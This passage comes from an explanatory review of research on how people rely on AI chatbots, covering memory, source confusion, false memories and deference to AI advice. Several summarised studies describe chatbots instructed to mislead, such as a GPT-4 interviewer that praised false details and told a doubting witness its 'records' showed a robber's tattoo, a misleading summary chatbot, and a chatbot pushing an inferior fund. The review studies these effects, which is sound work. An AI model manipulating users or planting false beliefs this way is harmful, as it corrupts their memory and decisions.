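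The participants knew what the models were good for and often consulted them before asking a person, but still felt they had to verify the output. They were comfortable trusting a model to polish text whose content they had already checked, but much less comfortable trusting it to supply facts they didn't know. One participant described AI as acting "as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

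The participants treated human experts differently. One said that she accepts what her supervisor tells her because he is much smarter than she is. She said that AI might know a bit more than she does, but that she decides what to accept from it. Her comments are closer to evidence of how people rank sources than the search-engine experiments are, because she defers to her supervisor more than to AI.

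Meske and colleagues argue that transactive memory theory would predict that people stop using an unreliable partner, but their participants kept using it and added checks. The researchers therefore suggest that people's directories contain "trust markers", which record that a source is useful on a subject but needs verification. The lighthouse reader's entry might be "good for finding books, but look them up".

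However, the participants were experienced users and were describing their own behaviour. The survey on AI-generated citations mentioned earlier is a reason to treat such self-reports with caution. Interviews can show that people think they should check, but not how often they do or what they believe when a check fails.

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) tested how the parts of such a partnership relate to one another in a larger survey of 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. To measure the outcome, they asked a single yes-or-no question about whether students had engaged in reflective or critical thinking, such as assessing the reliability of the output, when they used AI for an academic task. Students who answered yes also had to name a tactic, such as cross-checking the output with other sources. The researchers excluded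 26 people who gave no clear evidence of having used one.

They then fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions in which one measure can predict another directly or through measures in between. In this model, familiarity means practical skill in finding and organising information with AI.

| Predictor | Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated thinking ability | Familiarity with AI | 0.43 |
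| Confidence in working with AI | Familiarity with AI | 0.14 |
| Familiarity with AI | Dividing and coordinating work with AI | 0.64 |
| Familiarity with AI | Reworking the AI's output | 0.37 |
| Dividing and coordinating work with AI | Critical thinking | 0.23 |
| Reworking the AI's output | Critical thinking | 0.18 |
| Familiarity with AI | Critical thinking, directly | −0.07 (not significant) |

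Students' familiarity with the AI tool predicted their critical thinking only indirectly, through dividing and coordinating work with it and through reworking its output. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an indirect effect of about 0.15 for the first behaviour and 0.06 for the second. Akgun and Toker conclude that how students organise their work with AI matters more than how well they know the tool or how confident they feel.

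Most of the model fitted both countries equally well, with two exceptions. Familiarity was more strongly related to dividing and coordinating work in the United States (0.68) than in Türkiye (0.42). Confidence mattered mainly for students who rated their own thinking ability low, and this pattern was stronger in Türkiye. The researchers suggest cultural explanations but did not test them.

All the data came from one survey at one time, so the order of the steps is an assumption. Students who are inclined to think critically may become better at dividing up work with AI, rather than the reverse. The correlations with critical thinking were also weak. The strongest, for dividing and coordinating work, was 0.17, or about 3% of the variation.

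Akgun and Toker expected students to actively evaluate AI output only if they saw AI as a credible partner. But credibility had almost no correlation with critical thinking (0.027), and they dropped it before fitting the model. In this sample, students who found AI more credible were about as likely as the others to say they had assessed its output. Credibility may not affect checking, or it may lead some people to check less and others to use AI for work that needs more checking.

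Akgun and Toker describe an earlier survey that found a clearer pattern. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 specific tasks they had done with AI. People reported less critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it or evaluate the output themselves. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Akgun and Toker's students rated their confidence in general rather than for specific tasks, and their answers to the three confidence questions were similar enough to form one scale. People may judge themselves and the machine separately only when they have a particular task in mind, which is also when a check can fail.

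Neither survey recorded whether the AI's answers were right. A student who questions every answer and one who questions only the wrong ones would both have said yes, though only the second shows calibrated reliance.

### A partner that seldom says "I don't know"

Some critics doubted that transactive memory applied even to search engines, because a computer is only a tool for looking things up and nothing like a transaction takes place between it and a person. A chatbot fits the theory better in one respect, because it can ask what the user means and respond to the answer. But Meske and colleagues conclude that it lacks a lasting metamemory. Their participants found that a model learned what they knew during a conversation but lost this when they started a new one. Some chatbots can now keep information about a user between conversations, which would partly address this limitation.

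A more serious difficulty is that a model may not reliably indicate when it doesn't know something. When Ben asks Ana something she doesn't know, she can usually tell him so, and he learns where her knowledge ends without checking anything. Models differ greatly in this. In the tests of biomedical references described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to answer, while Ministral 3B nearly always named a paper that the researchers could not find. A made-up reference looks much like a real one, so a user won't correct her directory unless she checks the reference.

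Suppose the lighthouse reader gets 100 titles from her chatbot, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented. She checks ten at random, without error, and finds that two are invented. If she counts only the titles she checked, she will correctly estimate that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, though ten titles are a small sample. But if she assumes that all the unchecked titles are real, she will remember two failures in 100 and think it is right 98% of the time.

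This mistake matters when a later check fails. If she searches the good catalogue for another title and finds nothing, her belief that the book is real should fall from 0.80 to 0.17, but because she starts from 0.98, it will fall only to 0.71. She will side with the chatbot about a book that is probably invented, even if she weighs the failed search exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

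## What happens when a person's memory conflicts with the machine or loses track of the source?

A vague memory is a weak check on a chatbot's answer, but it is at least independent if the person formed it before asking. Talking to the chatbot can end that independence. Suppose the lighthouse reader wants to cite a book she once saw in a shop, and the chatbot gives the author's name as Hall. She might write "Hall" in her bibliography for any of three reasons:

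- Her memory has changed. She used to remember the name Hale on the cover, and now she remembers Hall.
- She is deferring. She still remembers Hale, but assumes that the chatbot is right.
- She has forgotten the source. She had no memory of the name, learned "Hall" from the chatbot, and now thinks she read it on the cover.

An experimenter who sees only the bibliography can't tell which of these happened. The experimenter also has to ask her what she remembers when the chatbot isn't there, whether this differs from what she would write down, and where she thinks she learned the name.

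If she is only deferring to the chatbot, she can still go back to her own memory when something makes her doubt it. If her memory has instead absorbed the chatbot's answer, the two will agree only because the memory came from the chatbot. Suppose, as before, that 80% of the chatbot's titles are real, and that her reading lets her recognise 30% of the real ones and 1% of the invented ones. Last month the chatbot showed her all of these titles, and that exposure alone makes 60% of them feel familiar, whether real or invented. She will now recognise 72% of the real titles and about 60% of the invented ones. Recognising a title should therefore raise her belief that the book is real only from 0.80 to 0.83, but she will raise it to 0.99 if she thinks the familiarity comes from her reading.

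### How people infer where a memory came from

The main theory of such mistakes is the source monitoring framework, which the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay published in 1993. Its central claim is that people usually infer where a memory came from by examining what the memory is like. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, list four kinds of feature that people use:

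- perceptual detail, such as the colour of a book's cover
- place and time, such as a shop on a wet afternoon
- emotion, such as surprise at the price
- traces of one's own thinking, such as the effort of working out a date

The reader probably saw the book if she remembers a blue cover and the shop's window, and probably inferred it if she remembers comparing two dates to work out when the author lived.

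People confuse two sources when both leave memories with similar features. A chatbot's answers all appear in the same window, in the same type and a similar tone, so a person may remember few details that distinguish a title the chatbot gave her from one she read on a website at the same desk. When the remembered details don't identify the source, people rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar something feels or how easily it comes to mind. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that AI text may be especially easy to mistake for one's own because it is fluent.

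People generally remember material better if they produced it themselves. But producing it alongside similar material from someone else can make it harder to remember which source each item came from. Landau and Marsh had people alternate between solving word puzzles and copying text an experimenter gave them, and they later attributed much of the material to the wrong source.

### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

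Zindulka and colleagues tested whether this also happens with chatbots. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. For each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, participants entered five ideas of a few words each. They thought of half the ideas alone and got the other half from a chatbot, pasting in its text. They then expanded every idea into a sentence, writing half of the sentences alone and half with the chatbot.

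About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. Whenever they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They also rated their confidence in each answer. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work, so few are likely to have prepared for it.

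Participants named the right source for 66% of ideas and 73% of sentences overall. The table gives the researchers' estimates for each combination, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| AI | Self | 38% | 79% | 80 |
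| Self | AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When the chatbot had supplied an idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants took credit for the idea about 62% of the time, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random. They were right about 0.6 times for every mistake, compared with about 12 times when participants did everything alone. Zindulka and colleagues describe this as a 95% fall in the odds of being right.

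The researchers conclude that mixing one's own work with the AI's makes sources especially hard to remember. Part of this pattern may come from the test, which displayed the sentences but not the original ideas. Someone who remembered writing a sentence might assume that the idea was theirs too. That assumption would be right whenever the idea and the sentence had the same source and wrong whenever they didn't, so people would score lower on mixed work even if they remembered equally little about the idea in both cases. It can't explain the whole pattern, because participants sometimes identified the idea's source correctly in mixed work.

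A statistical model that separates remembering from guessing gave lower figures. When participants recognised an item, they remembered its source an estimated 39% of the time for ideas and 62% for sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. Many said they used writing style as a clue, which could help explain why they did better on sentences.

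Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when sources were mixed, which is when people most needed one. When participants had done everything alone, they were about 11 points more confident in their right answers about ideas than in their wrong ones. With mixed sources, the gap was less than 2 points and could easily have been due to chance. At the end, participants also overestimated how many answers they had got right, on average by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas, a person who got 70% right would estimate about 78% at that rate.

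This experiment can show that people forget a source, but not that they defer to the chatbot or that their memories change, because no participant had to choose between a memory and a conflicting answer from the chatbot. The participants also worked with suggestions, which are neither true nor false. Zindulka and colleagues expect that people may also struggle to remember how they looked up a fact with AI, because they skip the page visits that would otherwise have left distinctive memories. If they are right, the lighthouse reader may remember an author's name that a chatbot gave her and feel sure that she already knew it.

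### Trusting a record over one's own memory

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reported three experiments in which a record conflicted with what people had heard. University students listened to a list of about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a computer file. Their screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When it came back on, they used the file to report the words they had heard. The first three lists were normal, but on the fourth, a researcher secretly added a word to the file while the screen was off.

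In the first experiment, all 72 students wrote down the added word and rated how confident they were that they had heard it. Their average confidence was 79% when the word was in the middle of the list, compared with 89% for real words. It was 46% when the added word was at the top.

Nineteen students wrote the word and then gave it 0% confidence. This resembles deference, because they reported what the file contained without believing they had heard it. They may also have thought their task was to copy the file, and they faced no penalty for copying an extra word. If the researchers had looked only at what people wrote, they would have concluded that everyone trusted the file completely.

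Few students worked out what had happened. The researchers first asked whether anything had stood out about the final list, then said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. A random guess would have been right about 5% of the time.

| Experiment and position of the word | Students | Showed some awareness when asked about the list | Picked out the added word |
|---|---|---|---|
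| 1, top | 36 | 44% | 53% |
| 1, middle | 36 | 14% | 28% |
| 2, middle | 40 | 20% | 28% |
| 3, top | 60 | 5% | 27% |
| 3, middle | 60 | 5% | 18% |

The second and third experiments could also detect changes in memory because they added a surprise test without the file. Students saw words one at a time and said whether they had heard each on the final list. In the second experiment, they said yes to the added word 60% of the time, almost as often as to words they had heard (66%). They said yes to completely new words only 2.5% of the time.

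In the third experiment, 78% accepted the added word while they had the file, and just under half did without it. The acceptance rate for real words without the file was 70%. Among students who had rejected the added word with the file in front of them, 26% later said they had heard it, compared with 4% for new words, though the 26% is only about seven people. These students may have remembered the word and forgotten that they had seen it only in the file, as the source monitoring framework would predict.

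These experiments are the closest analogue in memory research to trusting a machine's record over oneself. The students had heard the words less than a minute earlier and could check the file only against their own memory. When they checked the word that had been added to the file, they found nothing to confirm it, because they had no memory of hearing it.

Most of them made a mistake in accepting the word, but a reasonable one. In the third experiment, students without the file recognised 70% of the words they had heard and wrongly recognised 4% of new ones. Suppose they began 99% sure of any word in the file, since they had typed it themselves and the file had been right three times. By Bayes' rule, failing to remember a word should lower their confidence only to 97%. If the list had come from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the same failure should lower their confidence from 80%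 to 56%.

People could therefore accept altered files this readily and still be more careful with chatbots. A closer everyday equivalent to those files may be an AI-written summary of a meeting they attended, which they may treat as a record even though they did not write it.

Relying on a saved list can also cause false memories even when nobody has tampered with it. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that people who expected to have their lists later but didn't get them recalled fewer of the listed words and falsely recalled more words that had never been on the lists.

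### False memories from chatbots

The students' files contained an extra word but no reason to believe it, whereas a chatbot can repeat a false detail, elaborate on it and respond to doubts. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how this affects witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then assigned 50 to each of four conditions.

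The control group had no interview. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions from a written survey, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot running on GPT-4. Five of the questions contained false details. One asked about a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. The survey and the scripted chatbot moved on to the next question after each answer. The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to praise and elaborate on answers that accepted a false detail, and to tell people who rejected one that they were contradicting the evidence.

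Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen, and most did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants reported as real.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of false details that users accepted (1.82 out of five), though Chan and colleagues in places describe it as the share of users whom the chatbot misled. The share of users who accepted at least one false detail could be much higher.

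Conversation alone seems to have made little difference, since the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly. The GPT-4 chatbot's feedback probably caused the additional false memories. People who used that chatbot initially had more than three times the control group's rate of false memories, but only 1.8 times the rate a week later, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled. That increase was possibly because the same-day questions also mentioned the false details, such as a robber's tattoo, which may have felt familiar to everyone by the second test.

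Chan and colleagues also report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). But every false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people without false memories counted as zero. The difference may therefore largely reflect how many people had false memories rather than how sure they were of them.

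In one exchange in the study, the GPT-4 chatbot asked a witness about "the robber with the tattoo", and the witness replied that they weren't sure there was one. The chatbot said this did not match its records and that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. Afterwards, the witness reported having seen a tattoo.

The reply gave the participant both a reason to believe the claim and an explanation for not remembering it. A witness who thinks the police have better records, and that a tattoo was easy to miss, could reasonably defer to the chatbot and conclude that a robber had one. But the questionnaire asked whether the participant had seen the tattoo, and a yes could mean that they now remembered it or that they had accepted the chatbot's account. The experiment can't distinguish these, nor can it show whether people had forgotten that a detail came from the chatbot. To find out, the researchers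 would have had to ask separately what people remembered seeing and what the chatbot had told them.

Participants' ratings of how trustworthy the AI was did not significantly predict their false memories. People with less chatbot experience formed more false memories, as did people who said they were more familiar with AI technology in general.

A follow-up tested people's memory of facts they had read, which is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They were divided into five groups of 36. One group had no further contact with the material. The other four each had one further task, which was to read an honest AI summary, read a misleading one, discuss the article with an honest chatbot, or discuss it with a misleading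 one. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article. They could also answer "unsure".

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who talked to the misleading chatbot formed the most false memories. People who read the misleading summary formed slightly more than the control group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot group also remembered the fewest true points and had less confidence in them than people in the honest conditions. In the earlier robbery experiment, confidence in true memories had stayed the same.

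The comparison with the honest chatbot shows that merely discussing an article with an AI does not have the same effect. The question was also more precise, because someone who remembered that a claim came only from the chatbot should have said it was not in the article, even if they believed it. A yes is therefore better evidence that the person had lost track of the source, though they may have guessed that the article must have mentioned it.

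Pictures can have a similar effect without any conversation. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people saw original images and later saw AI-altered versions. AI-generated videos made from edited images led to the most false recollections, 2.05 times as many as in the control group.

In both chatbot experiments, the researchers deliberately made the chatbot mislead people. The results show what a chatbot can do to memory, but not how often an ordinary one does this by accident.

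### Writing a witness statement with GPT

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied people who used a version of GPT-4 that had not been instructed to mislead them. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second security video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes, and wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. Thirteen used the default model, and the other 15 used one that followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, with open questions such as "What color was the vehicle?" instead of leading ones such as "Was the vehicle red?" An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

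The two groups remembered about equally well, averaging 24.23 with the default model and 24.20 with the guided one. In the guided group, people who felt they clearly understood the event tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55). In the default group, people who felt this way tended instead to rate GPT's output as more accurate (0.66). The default group also judged the intruder more harshly.

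Open questions may help people notice how much they remember, while ready-made text may make them feel sure of whatever it contains. The evidence for this is weak because the study had so few participants. The researchers also compared many measures, and a correlation that is significant in one small group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. They had no group that wrote without AI and no memory test before the writing task, so the study can't show whether either version of GPT changed anyone's memory.

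The interviews are more informative about how people resolved conflicts. One participant noticed that GPT had added a voice, although the video was silent, and had it corrected. Plausible additions, such as the colour of someone's clothes, were harder to reject. Participants tended to blame their uncertainty on their own poor memories. The participant who had caught the invented voice left other details in, explaining, "I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it". Another person assumed that their account was right because GPT had not contradicted it.

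The default model also sometimes introduced new details in its questions. It asked one participant whether an accomplice was acting as a lookout, which the participant found helpful. Nobody had told GPT to mislead, but a witness with a vague memory could pick up a false detail from such a question, much as participants did in the experiment by Chan and colleagues.

Two participants reasoned that GPT had not seen the video and so could not help them remember it. This is a good reason to prefer even a weak memory to GPT's answer. Unless a participant had mentioned the colour of someone's clothes, GPT could only guess it from what people generally wear, while the participant had at least seen the clothes.

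## Do people follow AI advice when they do not know or have reason to doubt it?

People can follow a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, or despite already having one. If the lighthouse reader doesn't know who wrote a book, accepting the chatbot's "Hall" fills a gap in her knowledge, but if she remembers the name Hale, it overrides a belief. Researchers can study gap-filling by counting how often people say "I don't know" instead of accepting the chatbot's answer. Overriding is harder to study because researchers need to know what people would have answered without the chatbot, or what evidence they had against its answer.

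### Saying "I don't know"

Access to an AI can almost stop people from admitting that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. For each question, they could type an answer or decline to give one.

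The researchers chose details that few websites describe, because language models tend to make them up. Some participants could consult StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly every question wrong. They never saw the model's name. The main measure was judgment suspension, the share of questions for which a person left a blank, typed nonsense or wrote something like "I don't know". A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

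In Study 1a, participants put their questions to the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. Study 1b ruled out these failures as an explanation by showing participants who asked for advice one of three recorded answers that the model had given to the same question in Study 1a. The rate of judgment suspension was 44% among people without AI and 3% among people with it.

In the other three studies, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants also reported how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 left out the confidence question, in case it encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payment rule every time. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically beside each question, much as search engines now do with AI summaries.

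| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI got 10% right but had an average confidence of 75.9, which made them overconfident by 66 points. With money at stake, people with AI were still overconfident by 56 points.

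Displaying advice automatically had about the same effect as offering it, perhaps partly because people rarely turned it down. In Study 3, participants with no money at stake requested advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so they saw nearly all the advice they would have seen in Study 4.

### What money changed

When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often, on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. People with AI also got more answers right in all three studies. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected it more often.

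Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can use their own judgment when they have a motive to. But they did not record whether participants looked anything up, so some of the additional right answers may have come from participants who searched the web to avoid losing 10 cents.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often, but less so for people with AI. None of the three studies supported this prediction. In Study 3, money raised the rate of suspended judgment by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI, which could have been due to chance, and 6 with it. The researchers conclude that AI and money acted largely independently.

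That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In Study 3, the reminders about money raised the rate at which people with AI declined by 6 points, from 2% to 8%, so they declined more than four times as often. The reminders made people without AI decline only about 1.3 times as often. In relative terms, the reminders had a larger effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Even so, people with both AI and money at stake declined much less often than people with neither.

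Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% sure. Over the six questions, the average participant would have lost between 36 and 39 cents with AI and between 3 and 7 cents without it. A person who declined every question would have lost nothing. People without AI therefore also answered too often, so how often they suspended judgment is not an ideal for people with AI to match.

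### Filling gaps or replacing answers

If the AI had affected only the questions people couldn't answer, some "I don't know" responses would have become wrong answers, but the number of right answers would have stayed the same. The next table shows how people responded per 100 questions in Study 2 when no money was at stake.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 17 | 28 | 55 |
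| With AI | 1 | 10 | 89 |

With AI, people declined 16 fewer questions in every 100, but they also got 18 fewer right. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so those with AI would otherwise have got about 28 right too. This means that on at least 18 questions in every 100, people gave a wrong answer where they would have given a right one without the AI.

The people with AI scored about as badly as if they had copied all of its answers. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, one was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white uniform, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who always copied the AI would have been right about 6% of the time, or 11% if the researchers accepted "white". When no money was at stake, the groups with AI were right 7% to 11% of the time.

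But losing a right answer does not always mean overriding a belief. Many of the right answers that people gave without AI were probably guesses, since their average confidence was only about 30. Green is a natural guess for a turtle, and a cat is a natural guess for an Egyptian woman's pet, the subject of another question. A person who would have guessed "green" but wrote "grey" because the AI gave that answer may never have believed the turtle was green.

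Other participants may not have had a guess to give up, because they asked the AI before trying to remember. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so they can't separate these people from those who remembered a detail and abandoned it. Marcoccia and colleagues allow for both possibilities when they describe answers that people "knew, or could have reached".

### Was it sensible to follow this AI?

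Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. They received no feedback, and chatbots often answer questions about films correctly. Someone who couldn't remember a uniform and thought the AI was probably right had good reason to write down its answer, even with 10 cents at stake.

Much of that confidence would have been justified with newer models. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the study's list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five right and Claude got three, for a total of 13 out of 18 (72%). All three failed the question about the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The test was small, with one answer per model to each question, but an average confidence of 76 would have roughly matched their accuracy.

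The researchers' main reply is that the AI was nearly always wrong, so people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Its errors show that deferring had bad results, but whether deferring was reasonable depends on what participants could know at the time. The students who trusted a word list that a researcher had secretly altered were also wrong, but they had good reason to trust it.

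They also argue that advice which conflicts with a person's tentative answer should normally make her less confident and more likely to withhold an answer, whereas their participants became more confident. But a conflict should lower confidence only if the two sources are about equally good. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that the uniform is red and a 10% chance for each of seven other colours. An AI says it is blue, and she expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and to choose at random among the other colours when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 76% sure it is blue, so she is right to be more confident than she was before the AI contradicted her.

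The effect of paying for right answers is better evidence that people's deference was not entirely sensible. A person who thinks the AI knows more than she does should ask it at least as often when right answers earn money. Participants asked less often when they were paid, so some of those who asked without payment were probably saving effort or satisfying their curiosity. The payment rule may also have made people suspect a trick, or they may have thought that using the AI to earn money was cheating.

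Some of the recorded answers also gave participants reason to doubt them. One named Monica Bellucci, instead of Paola Cortellesi, as the actress who stars in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Another described Agatha's birthmark in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* as a pentagram on her neck, when it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Anyone who remembered either film well could have noticed the error. Comparing how often people accepted these answers with how often they accepted more plausible ones would show whether they did.

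Because the AI was almost never right, the experiments could measure overreliance but not underreliance or calibration. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Cognitive surrender

An experiment can avoid both problems by making the AI right on some questions and wrong on others, and by using questions that people can check in their heads. The Cognitive Reflection Test has such questions, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, which adds up to $1.10.

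*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments using an adapted version of this test. The 1,372 participants answered about seven questions each. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give each user right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

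Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from deliberately offloading a defined task, such as using a calculator for multiplication. On their view, someone who surrenders no longer constructs an answer and treats the AI's judgment as her own.

The 40-point swing in accuracy, which they take as the sign of surrender, shows how much people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's. It does not by itself show how little people scrutinised the answers, because anyone who gives the chatbot's answers some weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, including someone who thinks hard about each answer and misses some of the errors.

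These figures also imply that access to the chatbot raises people's overall accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time, since a right answer adds 25 points and a wrong one takes away 15. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, people would gain about 17 points. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse chatbot, which may not be true if they notice the difference.

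In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, expecting them to rely on the chatbot more because they had less time to deliberate. When the chatbot was right, it made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying. When it was wrong, it lowered their accuracy, as it had without time pressure.

In the third experiment, participants earned a reward for each right answer and learned after each question whether they had got it right. Unlike participants in the film studies, they could therefore discover that the AI made mistakes. Accuracy still fell when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers think that rewards and feedback may have partly reduced surrender. Because participants received both together, their effects can't be separated.

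People can learn from this kind of feedback that the chatbot is sometimes wrong, but they could not learn when to expect an error, because the errors occurred at random. They still had to work through the problems themselves to pick out the wrong answers.

People who trusted AI more surrendered to it more often, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). People who score higher on both may be better at finding the right answer themselves, which would make them better able to check the chatbot's. If so, the difference reflects people's ability to check answers as well as their willingness to do so.

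### Advice against the evidence

Following advice is harder to defend when the evidence on the screen is enough to show that the advice is bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. An investor could face such a choice if two funds tracked the same index but one charged higher fees. Making the right choice doesn't require an adviser's private knowledge, and no risk preference can justify choosing the worse fund.

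The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's product and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. This should have made people trust the advice less, since a bank that profits from one fund may recommend it even if it isn't good. But the chatbot was just as influential as before.

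Here the losses from bad advice were larger than the gains from good advice, the reverse of what Shaw and Nave found. At these rates, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 60% of the time for people to benefit overall. But this chatbot, unlike Shaw and Nave's, argued for a fund, so the results may reflect how persuasive it was as well as how readily people defer.

Still, some participants may have relied on the chatbot because they didn't understand how to compare the funds, not because they saw the evidence and set it aside. The screen contained the information they needed, but comparing two funds doesn't settle whether the advice is right for an investor who can't tell which fund is better.

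People may also resist less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought it was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more open to persuasion.

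Tomaino proposes that people don't bother to argue with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade. Two further tests support this account. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. When participants received a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage.

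Arguing back protects a person whose belief is true, but it also strengthens false beliefs, so someone who argues less with an AI will be easier both to mislead and to correct. The lighthouse reader would do better to check the chatbot's claim than to argue with it, because checking should change her mind only if the chatbot is right.

### Preferring people but following machines

Investment experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes suggest that people follow AI advice even when they distrust it, so distrust may not protect them from bad advice. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports on three of these experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in total. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real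 money at stake. After receiving a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, they could change the amount. The AI's advice influenced how much they invested about as much as a person's did.

In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations did not influence them any less. The paper suggests that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice.

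An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments of this design, with 138 and 578 people. In the first, the average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so people moved, on average, a little less than halfway towards the adviser's figure.

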